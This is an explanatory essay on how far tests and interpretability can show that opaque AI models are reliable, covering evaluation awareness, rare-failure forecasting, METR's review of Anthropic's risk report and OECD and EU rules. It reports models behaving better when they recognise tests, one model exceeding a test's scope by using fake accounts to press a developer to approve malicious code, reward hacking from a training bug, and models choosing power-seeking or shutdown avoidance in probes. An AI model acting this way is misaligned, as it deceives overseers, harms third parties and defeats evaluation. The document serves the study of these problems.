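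These rates usually come from counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning or identifies one when asked. A model can also react to signs of a test without mentioning them, so the true rates may be higher.

Recognising a test can change what a model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this research, describes an experiment that checked this directly. The model acted covertly more often when researchers removed passages about being tested from its reasoning and let it continue, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effect was clear but partial, and the speaker could not fully explain why.

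Another experiment listed by Longterm Wiki changed a model's internal numerical values instead of its text. The model then mentioned being tested in between 0% and 40% of cases, down from about 80%, and its misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. But in some open models, inserting or deleting remarks about a test hardly changes the answers to standard questions about safety, morals and politics. A mention of a test is therefore a reason to check a result, but it doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently outside a test.

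The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much evidence is lost when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 58% of 30,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 12,600 are informative, and if the model passes them all, they show a failure rate below about 1 in 4,200, instead of 1 in 10,000. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the recognised tests are a random selection. A scenario that gives an agent an obvious chance to do something terrible probably looks more like a test than a request to sort a spreadsheet does, so the model may recognise more of the tests that matter most.

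A dispute from October 2026 shows how hard test results can be to interpret. Britain's AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test. Good behaviour in the test can't settle the question alone, because we would expect it in either case.

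Tests that look more like real use should be harder for models to recognise. According to Longterm Wiki, when OpenAI based tests on real use of its products in December 2025, models recognised them as tests far less often than they did its ordinary pre-release tests. The new tests also uncovered "calculator hacking", an unwanted behaviour that GPT-5.1 had learned because of a bug in its training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring, and audits in which people actively try to bring out bad behaviour. Monitoring real use almost entirely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, but it finds failures only after they happen.

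### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three also leaves out useful information, because it counts only whether each test failed. A model that refuses a request for a poison recipe may have had one chance in a thousand of complying, or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict failures that have not happened yet.

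The elicitation probability of a request is the probability that it leads to the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request. If the unwanted behaviour is one exact answer, the tester can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to that answer's tokens. The elicitation probability is tiny for most requests, and much of the danger in a large service comes from the few requests for which it is highest.

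Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume, from the mathematics of extreme values, that −log Q(n) falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They calculate the elicitation probabilities for a small set of requests, fit a line to the ten highest after taking logarithms, and extend the line to larger numbers of requests. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test requests, using logarithms to base 10:

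| Number of requests, n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) | How the tester gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |

The model could easily have refused all 1,000 test requests. Yet the worst request in a million is forecast to succeed about one time in fifteen.

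To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared them with the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

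A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that close can still help tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least about 3.5 on average, or a factor of roughly 3,000. Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one exact sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of when the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

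They also forecast the chance that at least one request in a whole service succeeds, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where the p's are the elicitation probabilities of the n requests. This can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 20,000 chance of getting the recipe, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%.

The method also works for some behaviour that nobody is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote questions that gave a model a choice between an acceptable action and a bad one, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown, and asked them with 100,000 system prompts. Where no prompt in the sample had made the model favour the bad action, their forecasts of the highest probability of that action were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. They caution that answers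 to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

Like scaling laws, this method requires no knowledge of what the weights mean. But it extrapolates only the number of requests. Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests would be of the same kind as the test requests, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many requests as in the sample, whereas popular services handle billions a day. Testers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. If a model responds differently when it detects a test, the forecast will describe its behaviour in tests rather than in ordinary use.

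### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers who want to show that a model is safe therefore have to combine test results with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts this in unusual detail. One part covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer does not want. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but has gone unnoticed. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if these claims were wrong. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

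*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

The independent evaluation group METR had reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic then was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's tests for misalignment. In METR's October review of the new report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

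A model that could not carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect, whatever its aims. Testers can check for missing capabilities more easily than for good aims, although a model might hide what it can do. But this reassurance is much weaker than it may sound, because it weakens as models become more capable, and developers are working hard to make them so.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Passing many checks is weak evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would probably pass them too. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and the model then passes every check. If a well-behaved model would always pass and a misaligned one would pass only 5% of the time,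 the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.6%. If a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, it falls only to about 8%.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They also gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, though they removed nothing and did not change their conclusions. They did not test the models for this review, so their agreement that the risk was low is a judgement about Anthropic's evidence.

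## Whether reliability requires understanding

Tests leave a gap between what a model has done and what it will do. The last step of the argument assumes that only an understanding of the model can close that gap. Philosophers were debating this before chatbots became popular, mostly with medical software in mind. To get from "nobody understands these models" to "nobody can show that they are reliable", the argument needs four premises:

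- People should rely on a system only if they have good grounds to expect it to keep working where they use it.
- Tests and past results alone do not provide such grounds.
- Understanding the system's inner workings can supply what the tests leave out.
- Nothing else can.

Hardly anyone disputes that relying on a model requires good grounds, but people disagree about the other questions. The answers also differ between a program that reads X-rays and an agent that sends emails and runs code.

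### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to dispute the premise that tests alone cannot show that a system is reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though how it works is still uncertain. The best evidence for a treatment comes from randomised trials. Because patients are assigned by chance to get the treatment or not, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment, even if nobody can explain how it works.

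London also collects cases in which doctors trusted an explanation and were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, but stopped early because more of the treated people than the untreated were getting lung cancer and dying. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was usually a theory about why each would work.

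These cases show that a good trial is better evidence than a plausible theory. A correct explanation may still add something to a good trial, but that doesn't undermine London's argument, which is against a general rule that would keep accurate systems out of medicine because they are opaque.

### How far a model resembles a drug

Aspirin sold today contains the same compound as the aspirin tested in trials, but a company may change a model's weights, system prompt or tools every few weeks. Any change can have effects nobody foresaw, as OpenAI found when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

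Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions at particular doses. Doctors go beyond these approved uses, for instance when a patient is older or sicker than anyone in the drug's trials, and London counts such guesses as an ordinary part of medicine. But most people who take aspirin for a headache use it roughly as the trial patients did. People use the same language model for tax advice, love letters and database repairs, and no trial covers all of those uses.

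Human bodies change slowly, and a headache doesn't adapt to aspirin, so a drug trial from 1990 is still informative. Bacteria, however, do adapt to antibiotics. The drug kills the susceptible ones, the resistant ones multiply, and an antibiotic with an excellent record can stop working. Attackers can adapt to a language model much faster, because they can try thousands of wordings in a day and share the one that works.

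Doctors also knew more about aspirin than the comparison suggests. They knew its chemical formula and a good deal about the body, including that a slightly larger dose usually has a slightly larger effect. By contrast, slightly rewording a prompt can make a language model fail at a task it would otherwise do correctly.

A defender of London can reply that most of these differences come from how companies use models and have little to do with opacity. A hospital could take a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, freeze its weights and use it for nothing else. It could compare the network with specialists in a trial and repeat the trial after each update. The comparison with drugs holds up well for such a network. London asks for conditions of this kind, including that regulators restrict each system to tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate. London's argument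 is a good defence of opaque systems with one job, but it doesn't cover general-purpose agents, because they don't meet those conditions.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021) support this side in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* with a theory they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, people are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor may therefore believe a program's figure for a chemotherapy dose without being able to follow the calculation. Evidence that the program is reliable can come from comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that its results are not an accident of how it was built, its record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

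Durán and Jongsma also think explanations of an opaque system help less than they seem to. Another program usually produces the explanation, which might be a heat map of the parts of a picture that mattered. That program may be opaque too, so people need a reason to trust it, and explaining its output raises the same problem again.

This regress is easier to stop than Durán and Jongsma suggest. Lindsey and colleagues tested their account of the Dallas prompt by changing the model's features, without explaining the software behind that account. Under reliabilism, a method of explanation that often passes such tests is itself a source of evidence. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. Their abstract states that their approach "does not require transparency", but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. In *Response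 to our reviewers*, they say that critics commonly worry about their theory being used as an alternative to transparency.

Reliabilism also has an older difficulty, the generality problem. A single result can be described as the product of many processes, some broader than others. Suppose the dose program is right for 99% of adults and 70% of children, and children make up 5% of patients. Overall it is right about 98% of the time. A doctor with a six-year-old patient should go by the 70%, but can do so only if somebody thought to test children separately. Requests to a general-purpose model can be divided up in countless ways, and nobody knows which of them matter. Knowing how the model works would be one way to find out. Grote takes a similar view of medical AI in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it may stop people from ensuring that a model generalises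 or from making good decisions with its help.

Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. In one of Durán and Jongsma's examples, an algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, though both groups want to be safe. Durán and Jongsma leave that choice to doctors and patients. Their defence of believing an opaque system's output therefore doesn't extend to an agent that acts on its own output, which needs a further defence.

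### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics demand more transparency from machines than from people. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, but nobody asks for a record of what happened in the judge's brain. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, since people often decide on a hunch and justify the decision later.

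The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations of behaviour in terms of physics, of design, and of beliefs and desires. Courts and offices rely on the last kind, and Zerilli and colleagues think that comparable explanations should normally be enough for machines too. They support a right to an explanation, but they criticise a House of Lords committee that wanted a "full and satisfactory explanation" from any system with a substantial impact on someone's life, even if that meant delaying its use. They fear that such rules would keep accurate systems out of the fields where those systems could help most.

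Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces that argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency. Research on language models gives some support to the first premise. Claude's explanation that it added numbers by carrying the one was false in much the same way as a person's rationalisation. A model is also easier to study than a judge in one respect, because researchers can change a feature inside it and run the same case again.

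Hill accepts the comparison between opaque AI systems and human decision-makers for the sake of argument but denies that it settles anything. In Hill's view, the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly safe and much the same from person to person, while those of AI systems vary widely and change fast. An auditor knows to look for the ways a racist loan officer discriminates, but an AI system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill also wouldn't trust new kinds of people with decisions if they appeared as quickly as new AI systems do and had aims as foreign to ours.

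Exams work for people largely because we are familiar with how human abilities go together. A medical exam covers only a small part of medicine, but the people who pass it can nearly always be trusted to read a label and count tablets as well. Language models do well on some hard tasks and fail at some easy ones, so the same exam result is weaker evidence that a model can do what the exam doesn't test.

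Using many copies of one model also matters because they all share its weaknesses. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks has an independent 1% chance of being vulnerable to a certain trick. On average ten of them will be, and a swindler has to find those ten. If a company replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of one model that has a 1% chance of the same weakness, the average is still ten, but either all the copies have the weakness or none do.

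However, copies also help the case for machines. Testers can give a model 100,000 cases, or the same case twice as if it were new, which nobody can do with a human judge. What they learn applies to every identical copy. Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI and people had watched it for a long time. The objection is partly about how new and changeable these systems are, so a long record with a stable model could weaken it even if nobody learned what the weights mean.

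### Models that people can read from the start

London and Zerilli et al. worry that requiring understanding will reduce accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) calls it a "myth" that understanding and accuracy necessarily conflict. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to build models that people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matches an opaque model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are.

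One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A method Rudin helped develop produced a rule that predicts about as well. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can apply this rule by hand and would notice if a clerk had typed the wrong number of offences. A defendant can see what to object to, such as the use of age and sex.

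A medical case also supports Rudin. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe models that researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same records contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk. Ordinary tests on the hospital's records would have missed this danger, since the predictions were accurate there.

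London draws a different lesson from the case, arguing that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care and that the mistake would have been to use it for another purpose. London adds that a readable rule can also mislead, because people may mistake an association for a cause. This is right but incomplete, because somebody still had to notice that the prediction didn't match the purpose, and the researchers noticed because one of their models was readable.

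The philosopher Maya Krishnan challenged the premise that reliability requires understanding. She argued in 2020 that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it a poor tool for solving the problems that led people to ask for it. Those problems can often be addressed in other ways. An auditor who suspects discrimination can compare decisions about different groups, and a hospital that doubts a program's accuracy can run a trial. Such checks work well when people know what problem they are looking for, but in the pneumonia case nobody had set out to check asthma.

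Rudin's advice is of limited use for generative models. It works best for data in tables, where columns such as age already mean something, and nobody has yet built a readable model that can draft a contract. But it does rule out some uses, such as having a chatbot score loan applicants when a formula with five factors predicts repayment just as well.

### Looking inside for deception

Tests are least useful when a system may behave well only because it is being tested. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this problem central to its case for understanding models. Amodei argues that because developers can't see a model's mechanisms, they can't meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour, and so they struggle to rule it out. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The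 answers may be worth something, but they are obviously unreliable.

Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would get that far within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

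Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda used to think that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now calls this reasoning an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who reason this way judge the flaws of external testing more strictly than those of interpretability. Interpretability tools also make errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't easily show that there was none to find. Nanda later corrected the post because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path.

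Nanda expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people, but says that research is hard to forecast. For AI developed before that point, Nanda wants a range of imperfect safeguards. Interpretability is one useful safeguard because it tends to fail in different cases from the others. Combining it with another safeguard can therefore miss fewer cases than using either alone, though there is no guarantee.

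Nanda expressed a similar view in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, praising probes as a boring technique that works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from that December, describes how the DeepMind team stopped aiming for a near-complete understanding of models and turned to methods that it could check on practical tasks.

One of Nanda's examples in the talk is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal numerical values on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference while the model ran apparently stopped it from treating tests as tests, so the researchers could test it properly. This required access to the model's internals and a good idea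 of what to look for, but very little understanding of how the model works.

So far the evidence favours Nanda's view. The most helpful checks have been narrow ones like this, and nobody has come close to a scan that could rule out deception in a whole model. But Amodei's point about external tests still holds, because Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading and examining the model's internals helped to show that.

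### Two systems with the same test record

A commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same test results, nobody can tell them apart from those results. The commenter added that two models with the same safe output for every possible input would pose no problem. Understanding a model therefore matters because of the inputs nobody has tested, and how much it matters depends on how likely those inputs are and how much harm a failure would do.

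Understanding should make no difference for a program that suggests email subject lines. Next month's emails will resemble last month's, the user sees every suggestion, and a bad one wastes a second, so the buyer should choose the cheaper system.

The answer changes if a hospital has tested two dose calculators only on adults and wants to use one for children. If A scales the dose to body surface area and lowers it for patients with weak kidneys, a pharmacist can judge whether those rules make sense for a six-year-old. All the pharmacist knows about B is that it worked for adults. The hospital should prefer A unless it can run a new trial in children, and a trial would be wise for A too.

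Understanding A can also reveal a reason not to rely on it. If staff discover that A treats asthma as protection against pneumonia, they should not use A to decide whom to send home. They should also suspect that B has the same fault, because B did equally well on the same records.

For disasters too rare to show up in tests, an explanation helps only as much as people can trust it. By the rule of three, either system could still fail on up to about 3 requests in 10,000. Suppose the engineers' account of A implies at most one failure in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the account is wrong. In that case only the tests are left, so a cautious estimate of A's failure rate is

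0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 3/10,000 ≈ 4/1,000,000

This limit is 75 times lower than the limit from the tests alone, but still too high for anyone who needs one in a million. About three quarters of it comes from the chance that the explanation is wrong. No explanation of a whole language model is close to 99% certain.

Understanding a system should matter most when it may detect that it is being tested. If A's developers can show that signs of a test do not affect its behaviour, its 10,000 passes are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Without such evidence for B, the same number of passes may show only how B behaves in tests.

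In practice, two systems seldom have identical records, and the one people understand may be less accurate. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have cancer. If a readable system finds 90% of the cancers and an opaque one finds 95%, choosing the readable one means missing 50 more. London could fairly ask what benefit of understanding justifies missing them, especially if doctors confirm each positive result before treating anyone. Blackman takes a similar position in a 2025 review of the medical debate, finding a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that nobody can explain.

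Tests alone can therefore be enough for narrow systems that stay the same, but probably never are for general-purpose agents. Whether something other than understanding can make up for what tests miss depends on the danger. A hard limit, such as a cap on refunds, can do so for payments, but nobody can build one for bad advice or deceit. For those dangers, it is still disputed whether people can understand a large model well enough to rely on what they find.

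## Standards and rules that respond to opacity

Governments and companies have to decide what to require of AI systems before researchers agree on how well a system must be understood to be reliable. A rule can require an explanation, a documented process or a measured result. For example, a town that buys a chatbot to tell residents which benefits they can claim could require the supplier to explain why the chatbot told a particular resident that she could not claim. It could also ask for records of how the supplier tested the system and handled complaints, or require correct answers to at least 98% of a set of test questions. Nobody can fully explain a large language model's answer yet, but any competent supplier can keep records, and a model can pass a test even if nobody understands it.

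### The OECD's remedy of 2023

The OECD blamed a lack of understanding for behaviour that nobody can predict or constrain, but its remedy focused mainly on process and results rather than explanations. It wanted policymakers to encourage everyone involved, especially researchers, to develop rigorous methods of quality control, and standards for systems to meet at every stage of their life, suited to the context in which they are used. Besides regulation, it proposed funding for this research and minimum requirements in government purchasing.

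A buyer can set requirements through procurement without a new law. The town could require in its contract that fewer than one in 1,000 of the chatbot's answers be seriously wrong. By the rule of three, about 3,000 test questions without a seriously wrong answer would support the claim that the chatbot meets this limit. A test of that size is affordable for a benefits chatbot, even if the town repeats it after each update. But procurement rules protect only the people who use systems that governments buy.

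The OECD's call for quality standards is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the OECD's own claim. If nobody could constrain a model without understanding it, no supplier could make a model meet a quality standard, and the standard would be pointless. The OECD therefore assumed that developers could improve the behaviour of models they don't understand, and the evidence on training, filters and permissions supports that assumption.

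### What the AI Principles require

Three of the AI Principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) relate directly to opacity. Ministers revised the text in May 2024.

| Principle | Text of 2019 | Text since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | People affected should be able to understand an outcome, and to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it | People affected should get plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful"; separately, they should get information that lets them challenge it |
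| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk; those who build and run them should keep them traceable and manage their risks | Systems should also pose no unreasonable security risk; people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
| 1.5 Accountability | Those who build and run systems should answer for their proper functioning | They should also keep systems traceable, manage risks at every stage, and co-operate with suppliers and users |

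The change to Principle 1.3 matters most for opaque models. The 2019 text already limited the duty to what was consistent with the state of the art, but it based a person's ability to challenge a decision on the logic behind it. A developer can now reply that explaining the logic isn't feasible, and need only give a person who wants to challenge an output "information", which might be a copy of the data used and an address for appeals. In the report that proposed the revision, the OECD (2024) presented the changes to this principle as clarifications, but the new wording gives the person affected less, although it is more realistic about what developers can do.

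Principle 1.4, by contrast, became more demanding. The OECD added the passage on overriding and retiring systems because of discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. An operator can revoke an agent's permissions without knowing what any of the model's weights mean, and can also restore an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Repairing a model is harder because it usually requires more training, which can change the model's behaviour in other areas.

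An opaque model can also satisfy Principle 1.5. The principle calls for traceability of datasets, processes and the decisions people make while building and running a system. A developer can record all of these without knowing what procedure the model has learned.

OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to do their best to follow them. By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the AI principles. The OECD's evidence that the principles work is mostly a count of policies, which had reached 1,020 in 70 jurisdictions by January 2024. Its examples of progress on robustness and safety include Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions and several countries' laws on self-driving cars. These are evidence that governments have acted on the principles, but not that any system has become safer as a result.

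### Products built on somebody else's model

Under Principle 1.5 of the OECD AI Principles, each organisation is accountable for an AI system according to its role. As the OECD warned in 2023, it can be hard to tell who did what in a product built on somebody else's model, so the party best placed to reduce a risk may not be held responsible for it.

If an airline's assistant promises a refund that the airline doesn't offer, the cause may be the original model, another company's fine-tuning, an outdated policy document or the system prompt. The airline can check the document and the prompt. It usually can't see the training data, and the model's developer has never seen the airline's documents, so each can plausibly blame the other. A contract can require them to share their files, but even with every file, they may not be able to tell which part of the training led to the false promise.

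A court can avoid this problem by holding one party responsible whatever the cause. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had been misinformed about bereavement fares by a chatbot on the airline's website. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and the tribunal did not need to find out how the chatbot had produced the answer. A rule like this gives the airline a good reason to test its chatbot, but it helps less if the airline has no influence over the company that can fix the model.

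The OECD addressed that problem in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026. Due diligence here means looking for and dealing with harm that a company might cause or be connected to through its business partners. The voluntary guidance sets out six steps, from adopting a policy to providing a remedy. The OECD advises a company that uses AI to ask high-risk suppliers which serious risks they have found, how they ranked and addressed them, and how they track the results. If a supplier discloses too little, the company can consult academic studies, safety ratings or reports by campaign groups while it keeps asking.

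A company can also put conditions in its contracts, join with other customers to press a supplier, and run its own tests where technically feasible. The OECD (2026) suggests concentrating on "control points", the few large businesses that many others depend on. Its examples include developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. Instead of investigating every firm in the chain, a customer would check whether the developer does proper due diligence. The OECD admits that in some cases a customer may be unable to leave a supplier.

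Checking the developer saves a lot of duplicate work, but if the developer's assurance is wrong, every company that relies on it will be wrong too. A developer with excellent procedures may also never have tested its model on an airline's refund rules, so the airline still has to do that itself.

The OECD calls explainability crucial for learning from failures, and says that companies should explain the logic and main parameters of automated decisions that may significantly affect people. But it wants the factors and logic behind an outcome explained only "to the extent practicable", and warns that requiring explainability may make some systems less accurate. Rudin disputes that explainability must reduce accuracy, at least for data in tables. A language model can write a clear explanation of its decision in seconds, but such explanations often omit what influenced the answer, so a company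 could formally comply with the OECD's guidance while telling a job applicant something false.

The OECD describes its due diligence guidance for responsible AI as "a standard of improvement", not of perfection, and a company with an opaque model can follow most of it. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the campaign group OECD Watch, criticises the guidance for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but still considers it a useful resource. People can complain about a multinational company to contact points that governments run under the OECD's wider guidelines for business, but these offices mediate and cannot impose fines. The guidance is less than a year old, and there is no good evidence yet on whether it reduces harm.

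### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework in which organisations document the processes they use to follow the code.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* (2025) analyses reports from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD announcement, 2025). Many of the organisations test their systems with deliberate attacks and use AI tools to help evaluate them. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD.AI post about the findings, adds that developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger companies tended to have more advanced evaluation methods. Some participants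 found that writing their reports had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff.

The reports are hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, attributes their wide variation partly to the unstructured form. Some organisations reported on particular models and others on the whole company. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, notes that most described their risk management in general terms with few figures. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part.

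Under a voluntary scheme, a company that admits to problems could look worse than one that hides them. But without comparable figures, a buyer learns little about which model to choose. The developers of the best and worst models in Gray Swan's cheating tests could both truthfully write that they test their models with deliberate attacks before release. Independent test results would let a buyer tell the two apart without relying on either company's assessment of itself.

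In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework and opened it to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. More than 50 companies have pledged to report. The OECD's next review will analyse the reports received by 1 September 2026. Wider participation should make good practice easier to find and copy. But we won't know whether companies that report have fewer failures than those that don't unless someone collects data on failures from both.

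### Closing the evaluation gap

A company can assess risks conscientiously and still have no good estimate of them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, attributes the limits of such assessments mainly to the "black-box" nature of advanced models. It also cites the scarcity of data on past incidents and the difficulty of testing every possible use.

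Better tests would help with this. In 2026 Lee Tiedrich proposed a plan for them in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that does not necessarily represent the OECD's views. The gap is between how AI systems do in tests and how they do in use. Tiedrich wants evaluators to:

1. balance common standards with tests adapted to particular languages, cultures and uses
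2. test throughout a system's life, not only before release
3. build a profession of qualified examiners, with good ways of explaining results to businesses and the people affected
4. fit the tests to each organisation's role, so that a model's developer and the company that uses it test different things
5. develop the tests in an open process that draws on industry, governments, academics and civil society

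The fourth step suits the airline well because the model's developer can test for general faults such as flattery while the airline tests refunds. In the third step, examiners are supposed to protect companies' secrets, but outsiders need enough detail to trust the results, and the post does not resolve this conflict. METR's reviewers, for instance, judged Anthropic's monitoring partly on examples that the public could not see, so readers had to trust the reviewers' judgment.

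Governments have started building the institutions that this plan needs. Tiedrich counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body, and several large developers have voluntary agreements that let the US government test their models before release. Opaque models can be tested this way. But the plan is about organising evaluation and does not address the harder problems of how to test a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use and what score should be good enough. Tiedrich acknowledges that agents present new difficulties. More examiners and better standards will not remove these difficulties unless researchers also find better tests.

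### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. Many of its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply instructions that state the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and how people should oversee it. The instructions must also include information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable".

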